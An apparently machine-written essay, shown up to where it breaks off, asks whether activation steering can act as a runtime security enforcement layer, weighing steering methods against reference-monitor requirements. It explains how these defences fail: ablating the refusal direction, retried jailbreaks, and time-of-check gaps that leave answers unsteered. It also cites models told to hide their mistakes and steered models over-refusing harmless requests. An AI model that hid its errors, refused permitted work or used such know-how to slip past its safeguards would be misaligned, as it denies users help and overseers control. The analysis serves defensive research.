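# Can activation steering serve as a trustworthy runtime enforcement layer?

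## What must a security enforcement layer do, and what is activation steering?

Activation steering changes how a large language model behaves by altering numbers inside the model while it runs. It doesn't change the model's weights, the values set during training. An engineer finds a direction in the model's internal state associated with some behaviour, such as refusing dangerous requests or answering honestly, and shifts the state along that direction. An enforcement layer, a much older idea from computer security, is a component that makes a system obey a stated policy while the system is running.

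Some researchers propose steering as a safety measure for deployed models. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) suggest that it could serve as a "lightweight runtime defense". A classifier that reads prompts and answers can screen out malicious requests, but they argue that it cannot detect a model whose behaviour has drifted for reasons unrelated to the user's input, such as later training on narrow data that had broad side effects. Methods that harden a model during training have to anticipate the threat. Steering needs no retraining, and they cite evidence that misbehaviour caused by different training datasets shows up along similar directions inside the model, where steering acts. It also adds very little computation, because the basic operation is adding one list of numbers to another.

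The word "defence" can describe a measure that halves the number of bad answers or one that makes a bad answer impossible. Anyone deciding what a model may safely connect to needs to know which kind they have. Computer security has had a strict standard for the second kind since 1972.

### The reference monitor

In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to run their own programs on one shared computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reports an expert panel's assessment of the problem. The panel worried most about malicious users who already have legitimate access and write programs to subvert the operating system from within. Commercial systems of the day had controls, but their designers had built them to contain accidents.

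The panel's remedy was the reference monitor, which checks every reference that a program makes to data, a device or another program against a list of what that program's user may do. For example, a program that tries to write to a payroll file cannot reach the disk directly and has to go through the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel identifies the user the program is running for, checks the file's permissions, and either opens the file or returns an error. *Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) describes the monitor as a guard that bases its decision on the source of the request, the operation requested and the access rule. Nothing else affects the decision, including how well the program is written or why it needs the file.

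Anderson attached three requirements to the mechanism that does the checking:

- It must be tamperproof, because a check that an attacker can alter protects nothing.
- It must always be invoked. If some group of programs runs with the check suspended, those programs have become part of the security apparatus and must themselves meet the other two requirements.
- It must be small enough for analysis and tests "the completeness of which can be assured", since otherwise nobody can know that the check works correctly in all cases.

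The companion volume, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972), is blunter about size: small enough means capable of being proved correct.

The Honeywell 635, a computer of the period, had a hardware register that confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which is a kind of reference monitor. But programs had to call on the operating system, GCOS III, for input and output, and most of GCOS III ran with the memory check switched off. This violated the requirement that the check always be invoked. If GCOS III is itself counted as the monitor, then the monitor had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many for complete analysis, and Anderson adds that several penetration exercises against it had succeeded. The panel thought that security left out of the original design had little chance of being added later. That is a worrying precedent for activation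 steering, which engineers apply to a model after its training is over.

Later standards keep these requirements and make them more precise. *Engineering Trustworthy Secure Systems* (2022), a guide from the US standards agency NIST, says that a protective mechanism must be non-bypassable, evaluatable, always invoked and tamper-proof. Separating "non-bypassable" from "always invoked" is useful because a guard who never leaves the front door can still be bypassed through an open back window. The guide also extends tamper-proofing to the data a mechanism depends on, so protecting the kernel's code while leaving the permission lists open to editing would fail. It divides any such mechanism into two parts, one that decides whether to constrain and one that enforces the decision.

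The reference monitor concept, a standard for file access, can also be applied to a language model. NIST's glossary entry for the *general reference monitor concept* covers the properties necessary and sufficient for "any mechanism that enforces a constraint". In *The Reference Monitor Concept as a Unifying Principle in Computer Security Education*, Cynthia Irvine points out that the concept is neutral about policy, so it can apply whether the rule concerns payroll files or instructions for making a nerve agent. She also calls it an ideal and grants that real systems are imperfect. The US government's catalogue of security controls still carries the 1972 wording, but CSF Tools' *AC-25* listing shows the control in none of the standard low, moderate or high baselines, so government systems do not have to meet it by default. Because falling short of the ideal is normal, steering should be judged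 by which requirement it misses and how badly.

### What the policy depends on

Every enforcement mechanism depends on other parts of the system. The trusted computing base is all the parts of a system whose failure could break the security policy. Lampson and colleagues describe it as a small amount of software and hardware that security depends on, distinct from a much larger amount that can misbehave without affecting security. For the payroll file, the base includes more than the few lines of code that compare a request with a permission list. Lecture notes from the University of Wisconsin–Madison list the file system, the kernel, the configuration data, the password file and the programs that run with administrator rights. A text editor is outside the base because a bug in it may lose someone's work but cannot open a file that the kernel refuses to open.

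"Trusted" here means only relied upon. NIST defines trust as a belief that people may hold about something whether or not it is deserved, and reserves "trustworthy" for behaviour that demonstrably meets its requirements. Designers try to keep the trusted computing base small so that they can show it is trustworthy. For example, *ActPlane* (2026), which enforces rules on AI agents from within the operating system, puts the kernel's enforcement engine and the highest-authority rules inside the base and leaves the rule compiler outside, so that a compiler bug can weaken only the rules an agent has written for itself.

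### How a transformer produces text

Understanding what steering adds to the trusted computing base requires a rough picture of the model it acts on. Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network that *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) calls their standard architecture. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It converts each token of the input into a long list of numbers, then passes these lists through a stack of layers. Llama-3.3-70B, the main model in Herbster and colleagues' experiments, has 80 layers.

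Each layer updates the tokens' lists of numbers in two steps. An attention step brings in information from other tokens, so the list for "it" can reflect what "it" refers to. A feedforward step then processes each token's list separately. Lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2025) show that both steps add their results to a running total, the residual stream, rather than replacing the list they started from. The residual stream carries on to the next layer. An activation is the list of numbers that the model computes at one layer for one token. Below, the term usually means the state of the residual stream at that point.

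After the last layer the model converts the final activation into a score for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If token $i$ has score $z_i$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again for the next. A paragraph takes a hundred or more of these rounds. Because $e^{z}$ is always greater than zero, every token has some chance of being selected unless the software excludes the unlikely ones from the draw. Changing the activations changes the scores and therefore the probabilities, but it does not make any token impossible to select.

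### The steering vector

A steering vector is a direction in activation space that engineers add or remove during inference, that is, while the model is generating text, in order to change its behaviour. In the simplest form,

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

where $h$ is the activation at a chosen layer, $v$ is the steering vector, $\alpha$ is the steering strength and $h'$ is the activation that the next layer receives. With lists of two numbers instead of thousands, an activation of (2, 1), a vector of (0, 1) and a strength of 3 would give (2, 4).

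Most methods for finding $v$ and deciding when to apply it start from contrasting examples. To get a direction for honesty, Herbster and colleagues wrote 50 scenarios in which the model has made a mistake, such as overlooking a security hole in a code review, and the affected user asks about it. They ran each scenario twice, with instructions identical except for a closing line telling the model either to report truthfully or to deflect. They took the vector from the direction that best separates the two sets of activations, and scaled it so that a strength of 1 moves an activation by the average distance between the dishonest set and the honest one.

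Steering is structured differently from the file check. When the kernel decides to deny access, it also blocks the access itself, and no later component can reverse the decision. Plain additive steering makes no decision. It shifts every activation at the chosen layer in the same way, whatever the conversation is about. More elaborate versions test the activation first and steer only if the test comes out a certain way. But both versions rely on the rest of the model to enforce the policy. In the honesty experiments, steering worked best around layer 26, which leaves more than fifty later layers to turn a shifted activation into words. If those layers respond to the shift in an unexpected way, the policy fails even though the vector was added correctly.

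Under Lampson and colleagues' definition, the trusted computing base of a steering defence includes the language model, which is not small. Worse, the model also processes the user's prompt, and that user may be the person whose requests the policy is meant to constrain. Anderson's panel wanted to keep a malicious user's programs away from the checking mechanism, but in a steered model the attacker's text and the steering vector both act on the same residual stream.

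### Three claims about steering

Steering may still be useful, but this means that results about it can support quite different claims, and writers on the subject easily shift from one claim to another.

There is good evidence for the most modest claim, that steering changes behaviour on average. Herbster and colleagues used system prompts (standing instructions from whoever deploys the model) to tell Llama-3.3-70B to conceal its mistakes, and steered it towards honesty. A second language model graded the answers for honesty from 0 to 100. Scores rose to between roughly 62 and 77, and the text stayed fluent. These scores are averages over a set of test scenarios, so a 70 could mean that every answer was mostly honest, or that seven in ten were fully honest and the other three were lies.

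A stronger claim is that steering reduces risk. This depends on things that an average over test prompts leaves out: how bad the remaining failures are, how often real users run into them, and whether anyone is hunting for them. Suppose that steering cuts the share of harmful requests that a model fulfils from 10 per cent to 1 per cent. If the requests come from people who ask once and give up, harm falls tenfold, which is a large benefit. Now suppose that an attacker can keep trying, and that each try succeeds independently with probability $p$. The chance of at least one success in $n$ tries is

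$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

With $p$ at 1 per cent, the chance of at least one success is about 63 per cent after a hundred tries and about 95 per cent after three hundred, which an attacker with a script can make quickly. For a harm that needs only one success, such as a leaked password, the tenfold improvement only delays the attacker. The calculation also favours the defender, because it assumes that the attacker learns nothing from the failures.

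The strongest claim is that steering enforces a policy. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026), a formal study of when people may justifiably rely on AI systems, requires that the policy allow every controlled event the guard lets through. A controlled event is one that the system can suppress, such as sending a message or deleting a file, and the guard can judge it only on information that it observes. A single counterexample refutes a claim of enforcement, however well the guard performs on average. The file check could meet this requirement because opening a file is a discrete event that the check can either allow or deny. Designers who want the same for AI agents tend to put the guard at a similar point. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), for example, puts a reference monitor at the boundary where an agent calls its tools.

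Herbster and colleagues claim to offer a defence and report average scores, so it would be unfair to fault them for not proving enforcement. However, no amount of evidence for this weaker claim would establish the stronger one. Steering should be judged against the reference monitor when someone wants to rely on it in place of a barrier, for example by giving a model access to a company's payments and trusting steering to prevent misuse.

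### Four tests

NIST's criteria translate into four tests for a steering defence. The same tests apply to the file check, where they are easier to picture.

| Test | For a file check | For activation steering |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Does every file access go through the kernel's check? | Does the steering act on every computation and every kind of behaviour that the policy concerns? |
| Resistance to bypass | Can a program reach the disk by another route? | Can some input produce the forbidden result while the steering is running? |
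| Resistance to tampering | Can anyone without authority change the kernel or the permission lists? | Can anyone without authority change the vector, its strength, the code that adds it, or the model's weights? |
| Verifiability | Can analysts show that the check is correct in all cases? | Can analysts show that the shifted activations lead to permitted behaviour in all cases? |

The distinction between coverage and bypass is sharper for steering than for files. Software can add the vector at every token, which literally satisfies "always invoked", but the model may still misbehave in ways the vector doesn't affect. For example, a direction for refusing dangerous requests may not stop an agent from quietly deleting the wrong records. This is a gap in coverage, and it can occur without an attacker. A bypass occurs when someone gets the model to produce behaviour that the steering does address.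 NIST asks that protection take account of adversaries without depending on detailed knowledge of their methods, so success against a fixed list of known attacks is weak evidence. An adaptive attack, designed against the particular defence in use, is a much better test.

The weights belong in the third row because a steering vector has meaning only relative to the model it came from. Retraining the model may change the vector's effect, so the protection can be lost even if the vector file is intact and its permissions are set correctly.

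Verifiability is the hardest requirement to replace with something easier. The usual substitute is to hire people to try to break into the system. The Air Force had such groups, known as tiger teams, and every one the panel knew of had succeeded. Anderson doubted their value as evidence of safety. If a team breaks in, the owners learn of a flaw but not whether others remain, and if it fails, he wrote, one can conclude only that "the security state of the system is unknown".

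## How do steering methods change a model's activations?

Engineers extract a steering vector before deployment, and a short piece of code applies it while the model runs. Any programmer can read that code in a few minutes, but whether it does anything useful depends on the examples used to extract the vector and on the rule that sets how far each activation moves.

### Finding a direction

*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) introduced a method that needs only one pair of contrasting prompts and subtracts the activations for one from the activations for the other. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) replaced the single pair with hundreds, so that the quirks of any one pair mostly average out. In the version that *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes, each pair is a multiple-choice question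 written twice, once followed by the answer that shows the behaviour and once by the answer that doesn't.

The usual calculation is a difference of means:

$$v = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} h(x)$$

Here $P$ is the set of examples with the behaviour, $N$ is the set without it, and $h(x)$ is the activation at the chosen layer. If the average activation is (4, 5) over $P$ and (4, 1) over $N$, subtracting the second from the first gives the vector (0, 4). Its first number is 0 because both averages have the same first number.

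A steering vector's meaning depends on which examples are contrasted to compute it, and researchers looking for a refusal direction have chosen quite different contrasts. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) compared 128 harmful instructions with 128 harmless ones. A safety-trained model refuses the harmful set and answers the other, so the resulting vector mixes the harmfulness of the request with the decision to refuse it. *AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) started with 720 harmful prompts and compared those the model refused with those it answered, which holds harmfulness roughly constant. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) held the request itself constant by attaching typical refusing or complying openings, such as "Sorry I can't" or "Sure! Let me", to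 each of 100 ordinary instructions, which gave 10,000 pairs.

The two sets usually differ in more than the intended concept. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) lists differences in length, syntax, shared vocabulary, answer format and task framing, and warns that the direction may encode these artifacts instead of the concept. This is a danger for a safety measure because a vector that partly encodes the style of an apology would score well on any test that counts apologies.

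The model computes an activation for every token, so researchers also have to choose which tokens to record from. Arditi and colleagues recorded activations at the formatting tokens between the user's instruction and the model's reply. Herbster and colleagues averaged activations over all the tokens of the reply, which suits a trait like honesty that appears throughout an answer.

Instead of subtracting averages, Herbster and colleagues trained a probe by logistic regression. It estimates the probability that an activation $h$ came from an honest answer:

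$$P(\text{honest}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

The dot product $w \cdot h$ multiplies $w$ and $h$ entry by entry and adds the results. Training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. Dividing $w$ by its length gives a direction $d$ of length 1. The regression also gives a threshold, $m = -b/\lVert w \rVert$, which is the point along $d$ where the probe gives even odds. Herbster and colleagues found that their direction closely matched the difference of means at every layer, so the main gain from the regression was the threshold.

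Lee and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the line along which the pooled examples vary most. That line captures refusal only if refusal is the largest difference among the examples.

### Layer, strength and token positions

A steering direction can be computed at every layer, but most of these directions are not useful. Arditi and colleagues computed one candidate for each combination of layer and token position, then tested them all on 32 harmful and 32 harmless held-out instructions. They kept the vector that best stopped refusals when removed and caused them when added, while changing little else. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* reports that middle layers work best. In *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024) found that steering at a poorly chosen layer either left the model's behavior unchanged or made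 it produce nonsense.

Steering strength has the same two failure modes. Herbster and colleagues searched for the setting with the highest honesty or compassion score among those that kept at least 90 per cent of the unsteered model's coherence. This is a sensible compromise, but it is tuned to the average test prompt. In *AdaSteer*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025) found that the amount of steering needed to make models refuse jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) varied with the kind of jailbreak. A fixed strength will therefore be too weak for some attacks or needlessly strong for other prompts.

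Methods also differ in which tokens they steer. Contrastive activation addition changes only the positions after the prompt, whereas Arditi and colleagues change every position. Herbster and colleagues support both. If a method steers only the reply, later layers can still use attention to draw on unaltered activations from the prompt, including those from the user's input. Marshall and colleagues therefore edit every token at their chosen layer, so that nothing in the residual stream bypasses the edit.

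### Adding and removing a direction

To compare the formulas in two dimensions, let an activation be $h = (3, -2)$ and the direction be $d = (0, 1)$. The second coordinate measures honesty, with 0 or more counting as acceptable, and the first stands for everything else the model represents. The projection of $h$ onto $d$, $\rho = h \cdot d$, is how far $h$ lies along $d$, which here is −2.

Fixed addition is the basic formula, $h' = h + \alpha v$. A push of 2 moves (3, −2) to (3, 0), which is just acceptable. The same push moves (3, −5) to (3, −3), which is still unacceptable, and moves (3, 1), which was already acceptable, to (3, 3). Marshall and colleagues say the method's main limitation is that it doesn't account for how much of the behaviour is already present, so $\alpha$ alone doesn't determine the outcome.

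Directional ablation removes a direction altogether:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot d)\,d$$

Ablation removes an activation's component along a chosen direction. If that direction is the second coordinate, both (3, −2) and (3, 1) become (3, 0). Arditi and colleagues ablated the refusal direction at every layer and every token, which prevented their models from representing it anywhere in the residual stream. The models then stopped refusing harmful requests. A defender would instead ablate a direction associated with something unwanted, such as deception.

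Ablation treats zero as the point where a behaviour is absent. Marshall and colleagues argue that nothing justifies this, since the typical level of most behaviours inside a network isn't zero and typical activations lie far from the origin. Suppose that harmless prompts average 4 along the refusal direction and harmful ones average 9. Setting both to 0 puts the model in a state that it never normally enters. On one model with an unusual architecture, ablation did produce gibberish. Their alternative, affine concept editing, removes the existing component and puts back a known amount:

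$$h' = h - (h \cdot d)\,d + (\mu^- \cdot d)\,d + \alpha v$$

where $\mu^-$ is the average activation of the examples without the behaviour and $v$ is the difference of means. Now $\alpha = 0$ sets the activation to the typical level when the behaviour is absent and $\alpha = 1$ to the typical level when it is present, whatever the prompt. The same model then wrote coherent text. For refusal, though, control that ignores the prompt is the wrong kind of control. With $\alpha = 1$, Llama 3 8B refused to list things to consider before a career change.

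### Steering only when a test is met

Researchers moved to conditional steering because of over-refusal. When Sheng and colleagues added a refusal vector on every prompt, Llama-3.1-8B refused all the jailbreaks in their main test, but it also answered only 4 per cent of a set of safe questions with alarming wording, such as how to kill a Python process.

Conditional Activation Steering, or CAST, which Lee and colleagues introduced, uses two vectors. The behaviour vector $v$ pushes towards refusal. The condition vector $c$ serves to detect the kind of prompt that should trigger the push:

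$$h' = h + f(h)\,\alpha v, \qquad f(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \mathrm{sim}(h, \mathrm{proj}_c h) > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The term $\mathrm{proj}_c h$ is the part of $h$ that lies along $c$. Cosine similarity, written sim, is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. To build a condition vector for harmful requests, Lee and colleagues generated 4,050 harmful prompts in 45 categories and matched each one with a harmless instruction.

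An automated search then picks the layer to test, the threshold $\theta$, and whether to steer when the similarity is above or below $\theta$. It keeps the combination with the best F1 score, which combines the share of harmful prompts that the test catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. For Hermes 2 Pro, the search chose layer 7 and a rule that steers when the similarity is below 0.048. A prompt is therefore treated as harmful when its activation is almost at right angles to the vector for harmfulness. This rule separates the training examples well, but it isn't an intuitive definition of harm.

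CAST is rather like a programmable access policy. Operators can combine conditions, for example to refuse any prompt that contains hate speech or asks for a legal opinion. They can also reverse a comparison, so that a health assistant refuses everything except health questions.

The timing of the test differs from that of an access check, however. Lee and colleagues describe conditions that might arise in the prompt or in the generated text, but according to *C-ΔΘ* (2026), their implementation saves computation by running the test only while the model reads the prompt. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) adds that once the test triggers, steering stays on for the whole answer. It is more worrying for a defender when the prompt does not trigger the test, because the model then writes the whole answer unsteered, whatever it goes on to say. Security engineers call this a gap between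 the time of check and the time of use.

### Correcting each activation by what it lacks

Herbster and colleagues test every token, and let the size of the correction depend on the size of the problem. Both of their conditional methods leave an activation alone if its projection $\rho$ is at or above the probe's threshold $m$. Below the threshold, steering to a target projection moves it to a chosen value $t$:

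$$h' = h + (t - \rho)\,d \quad \text{if } \rho < m$$

They set $t$ to the average projection of honest answers plus $\alpha$ standard deviations. Steering to a mirrored projection reflects the activation across the threshold:

$$h' = h + 2\alpha(m - \rho)\,d \quad \text{if } \rho < m$$

A strength of 1 gives a full reflection, so an activation two units short of the threshold ends up two units past it.

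Activation capping, from Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, brings a low projection up to a floor and no further:

$$h' = h - \min(h \cdot d - \tau,\ 0)\,d$$

If the projection already exceeds the floor $\tau$, the minimum is zero and the activation doesn't change. Their direction concerns character rather than honesty. To compute it, they had models answer questions as themselves and in up to 275 roles, such as a ghost, a bard or a reviewer, then subtracted the average role-playing activation from the average default one. They aim to keep a model in its usual helpful persona during long or emotionally charged conversations.

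With the threshold and the floor at 0 and the target at 1.5, the methods treat the two example activations as follows.

| Method | (3, −2) becomes | (3, 1) becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed addition of 2 | (3, 0) | (3, 3) |
| Directional ablation | (3, 0) | (3, 0) |
| Target projection | (3, 1.5) | (3, 1) |
| Full mirroring | (3, 2) | (3, 1) |
| Capping | (3, 0) | (3, 1) |

The activation (3, 1) in the right-hand column was already acceptable, so changing it can only do harm, which is the argument for conditional steering. Fixed addition moves it further along the direction than necessary, perhaps to values that later layers rarely receive, and ablation removes the honesty component it already had. One such change may not matter, but the code repeats it at every token of every harmless conversation.

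The three conditional rules behave differently near the threshold and far below it. Target projection moves an activation at −0.1 to 1.5 but leaves one at 0.1 unchanged, so the slightly worse of the two ends up well ahead. Mirroring has no such jump, but it reverses the order of all activations below the threshold, and one at −10 moves to 10, further in the honest direction than any other. Capping avoids both effects and makes the smallest change of the three, but it may also be the easiest for the rest of the model to undo. Lu and colleagues had to cap several adjacent layers at once before they saw useful effects, and settled on 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. They don't explain why several layers were needed, but one plausible reason is that each layer adds to the residual stream and can push the projection back down.

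### Computing the push from the prompt

AdaSteer replaces the yes-or-no test with a sliding scale. Zhao and colleagues compute two directions. The rejection direction separates harmful prompts that the model refuses from harmful prompts that it answers. The harmfulness direction separates harmless prompts that the model answers from harmful prompts that it answers. The steering formula has a vector and a strength for each:

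$$h' = h + \alpha_r v_r + \alpha_c v_c$$

The strengths depend on where the prompt starts. If $\mu$ is the average activation of harmful prompts that the model answered, the position along the rejection direction $d_r$ is $p_r = (h - \mu) \cdot d_r$, and

$$\alpha_r = w_r\,p_r + b_r$$

with $w_r$ and $b_r$ fitted to data. The further a prompt lies from refusal, the harder the push towards it. A second formula of the same form sets $\alpha_c$, so that prompts that look harmless get a push towards compliance. Zhao and colleagues define $v_c$ by projecting the harmfulness direction onto the rejection direction, which means that both vectors lie on one line. So although AdaSteer measures two properties of a prompt, it only ever moves activations towards refusal or away from it.

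AlphaSteer has no explicit test at all. Sheng and colleagues multiply the activation by a matrix $\Delta$, a grid of numbers that turns one list into another, and add the result:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\Delta h$$

They want $\Delta h$ to be roughly zero for harmless prompts and roughly equal to the refusal vector $r$ for harmful ones. To get the first property, they record activations for about 14,000 harmless prompts and find the directions in which those activations hardly vary from zero. Mathematicians call the set of directions with no component at all the null space. Real data rarely leave any direction completely empty, so Sheng and colleagues typically treat the emptiest 60 per cent as if they were. A projection matrix $P$ discards everything else, and they then fit a second matrix $\tilde\Delta$ to 2,000 harmful prompts:

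$$\Delta = \tilde\Delta P, \qquad \tilde\Delta = \arg\min\ \lVert \tilde\Delta P H_m - R \rVert + \beta \lVert \tilde\Delta P \rVert$$

The columns of $H_m$ are the harmful activations, the columns of $R$ are copies of $r$, and the $\beta$ term discourages overfitting. The fit takes about 90 seconds for an 8-billion-parameter model.

In the two-dimensional example, suppose that every harmless training prompt had an activation of the form $(x, 0)$. Then $P$ keeps only the second number. If the fit turns −2 into a push of +2, the activation (3, −2) moves to (3, 0). But a matrix scales its input, so the acceptable activation (3, 1) gets a push of −1, which is in the wrong direction. Real activations have thousands of dimensions and the example exaggerates, but it shows that AlphaSteer protects activations that resemble its harmless training data, rather than harmless activations in general.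 When Sheng and colleagues cut the harmless data from about 14,000 prompts to 3,000, the share of safe questions that sound alarming that the model answered fell from 91 to 58 per cent.

*Don't Lose Focus* (2026) describes two other variants. One rotates activations within a plane instead of adding to them, and the other builds a new vector from each input's content. But the four state-of-the-art methods that *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail et al., 2026) compares are an always-on refusal vector, CAST, AdaSteer and AlphaSteer.

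### Barrier steering

All of the thresholds above either cut activation space with a flat boundary or compare an angle with one fixed vector. In *Barrier Steering*, Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026) allow the boundary to curve. They train a small neural network to compute a number $b(h)$ from an activation $h$, and define the safe set as all activations for which $b(h) \ge 0$. The idea comes from control theory, where engineers use control barrier functions to keep robots and other moving systems within safe limits.

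The training data are answers that people or automated classifiers have labelled safe or unsafe. Training lowers a total penalty:

$$\sum_{\text{safe}} \max(0,\ -b(h)) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{\text{unsafe}} \max(0,\ b(h) + \varepsilon)$$

The penalty increases when a safe activation falls outside the set or when an unsafe one fails to lie outside it by at least a margin $\varepsilon$. Each token gets the label of its whole answer, so even the polite opening words of a bomb recipe are labelled unsafe. This makes the labels noisy, but it may help the network detect an unsafe answer early.

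While the model generates text, Tran and colleagues treat the change from the previous token's activation $h_{t-1}$ to the current one $h_t$ as a step. If $h_t$ is outside the safe set, they replace that step with the closest step $u$ that heads back towards safety fast enough:

$$\min_u\ \lVert u - (h_t - h_{t-1}) \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla b(h_t) \cdot u + \alpha\,b(h_t) \ge 0$$

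The gradient $\nabla b$ points in the direction in which $b$ rises fastest. The new activation is $h_{t-1} + u$.

In a two-dimensional example, let $b(h)$ be the second number, so that the gradient is (0, 1). Take $\alpha = 0.5$, a previous activation of (2, 0.5) and a current activation $h_t$ of (3, −2), which makes the step (1, −2.5). Since $b(h_t) = -2$, the condition requires the second part of the step to be at least 1. The closest step that meets this condition is (1, 1), which changes the current activation to (3, 1.5). If the previous activation were (2, 1), the result would be (3, 2). The correction therefore depends on the previous activation as well as the current one. If the boundary is curved, the gradient describes it only near $h_t$, so the calculation may be inaccurate for a long step.

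A policy may have several parts, such as avoiding harm and protecting privacy, each with its own function $b_k$. Tran and colleagues merge them into one smooth function that is positive only when every $b_k$ is. A formula then gives the step without a search. An earlier method that looked for a nearby safe activation by trial and adjustment was at least 58 times slower.

### The classifier inside conditional steering

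Every conditional method uses a classifier to separate the activations it will change from those it won't. In CAST the classifier is the similarity test, in the methods of Herbster and colleagues it is the probe, and in barrier steering it is the sign of $b(h)$. AdaSteer and AlphaSteer sort activations by how much to change them. Like any classifier, each of these methods raises false alarms and misses cases that it should catch.

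These errors can be frequent. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* tuned CAST's test on three small models to reduce toxic text, and the best F1 scores were between 70 and 73 per cent. An F1 score of 70 per cent could mean that the test catches 70 per cent of the relevant prompts and that 30 per cent of its alarms are false. Lee and colleagues had better results on harmful requests. With CAST, Hermes 2 Pro refused 83.3 per cent of them, up from 19.3 per cent without it, and refused only 2.4 per cent of harmless requests.

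A wrongful refusal rate of even 2.4 per cent is high when harmful requests are rare. If one request in a thousand is harmful, then out of a million requests the steered model would refuse 833 harmful ones and miss 167. It would also refuse nearly 24,000 harmless requests, about 10,000 of which it would have refused without steering. The search that sets CAST's threshold doesn't account for how rare harmful requests are, because it uses equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples and gives both kinds of error equal weight.

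False alarms also cluster in areas that nobody thought to test. When Sheng and colleagues applied CAST to three models, all three scored zero on two sets of mathematics problems. On Llama-3.1-8B, most of the questions fell on the harmful side of the threshold, so the model refused to answer them. Sheng and colleagues tuned CAST themselves for a comparison with their own method, so these results may not show CAST at its best. Tuning seems to matter a great deal. Against the same well-known jailbreak on the same Gemma model, CAST succeeded 91 per cent of the time in their experiments and 8 per cent in those of Zhao and colleagues.

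The harm from a false alarm depends on the steering it triggers. In CAST, the user loses the whole answer. Capping does less harm. Lu and colleagues set the floor at about the average projection of the model's ordinary answers, so a large share of acceptable activations must fall below it. But the correction raises their projections only slightly, and the models' scores on general tests stayed about the same.

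Misses are harder to soften. Let $q$ be the share of harmful requests that the classifier misses, $p_0$ the chance that the unsteered model complies with one of those, and $p_1$ the chance that it complies with a request that the classifier caught, despite the steering. The overall chance of a harmful answer to a harmful request is

$$q\,p_0 + (1 - q)\,p_1$$

If the classifier misses 10 per cent of harmful requests and the unsteered model complies with 80 per cent of those, then 8 per cent of harmful requests succeed even when steering works perfectly on the rest. Increasing the steering strength can reduce $p_1$ but not the first term, because CAST multiplies the steering vector by zero on missed requests.

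## What kinds of rule can steering enforce?

Whether a mechanism can enforce a rule depends partly on what it can observe and what it can do in response. A more accurate classifier would let conditional steering miss fewer harmful requests, but it wouldn't change what steering can observe or do. Computer scientists worked out how these two factors limit runtime monitors years before anyone steered a large language model.

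### Monitors that stop a program

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) studies monitors that watch a program step by step and terminate it if the next step would break the policy. Reference monitors and firewalls are examples. One policy it discusses forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file, which prevents the program from leaking the contents. The monitor needs only two states. It starts in "no file read" and moves to "file read" when the program first reads a file. From then on, it terminates the program at any attempt to send.

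Schneider proved that such monitors can enforce only safety properties, which are rules whose every violation can be recognised after a finite number of steps in a run. A monitor observes a single run, so the rule must classify each run as good or bad on its own. The monitor has no information about the future, so it must stop a run that currently violates the rule even if later steps would have corrected the violation. It also has to act after a finite number of steps, so every bad run must have broken the rule by some point.

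Access control meets these conditions, but some other security goals don't. "No user is denied the printer forever" is not a safety property, because however long a user has waited, access might still come later. Secrecy can also fail to meet the conditions, because whether a program's output reveals a secret depends on whether a different secret would have changed the output, and a monitor that observes only one run cannot make that comparison.

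Even a safety property may be unenforceable. A rule that nobody waits more than ten seconds is broken at a clear moment, but terminating the program doesn't stop time from passing. Schneider's monitors therefore need enough control over the program to prevent violations. They must also see every relevant step and be isolated from the program, much as Anderson's panel had required.

### Monitors that hold actions back

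*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) describes a more powerful monitor, the edit automaton, which can suppress an action that the program attempts and insert one that it didn't. It can therefore hold back a series of actions, report success to the program, and release the whole series once it proves legitimate. For example, a database transaction may be invalid until its last step. An edit automaton can hold back the steps until the transaction is complete, but a monitor that can only terminate programs would have to kill every such transaction at the start.

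The same idea works on machines. Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties*, put an enforcer between a faulty cruise controller and a car that must stay more than 10 metres behind the one in front. In their worked example, the enforcer delays one command to accelerate by about 0.3 seconds, suppresses another, and later inserts its own command to slow down. *Withholding the Completing Chunk* (2026) describes a monitor that checks a language model's output in chunks and holds back the chunk that would complete a forbidden pattern.

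Ligatti and colleagues require any monitor to be sound and transparent. Soundness means that the monitor's output always obeys the policy, and transparency means that the monitor preserves the meaning of any run that already obeyed it. They also point out that a monitor can't always delay an action before deciding whether to allow it. For example, it can't pretend to send an email, wait for the program to handle the reply, and then decide whether to send it, because no reply will come until the email is sent.

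### A gate in front of an agent's tools

AI agents take many irreversible actions, such as sending email and moving money. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) asks which rules a gate can enforce if it must decide before each action takes effect. The gate receives the history of completed actions and the proposed action, then allows the proposed action, blocks it or substitutes a different one.

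Ray's running example is an assistant that handles a user's email and payments under three rules:

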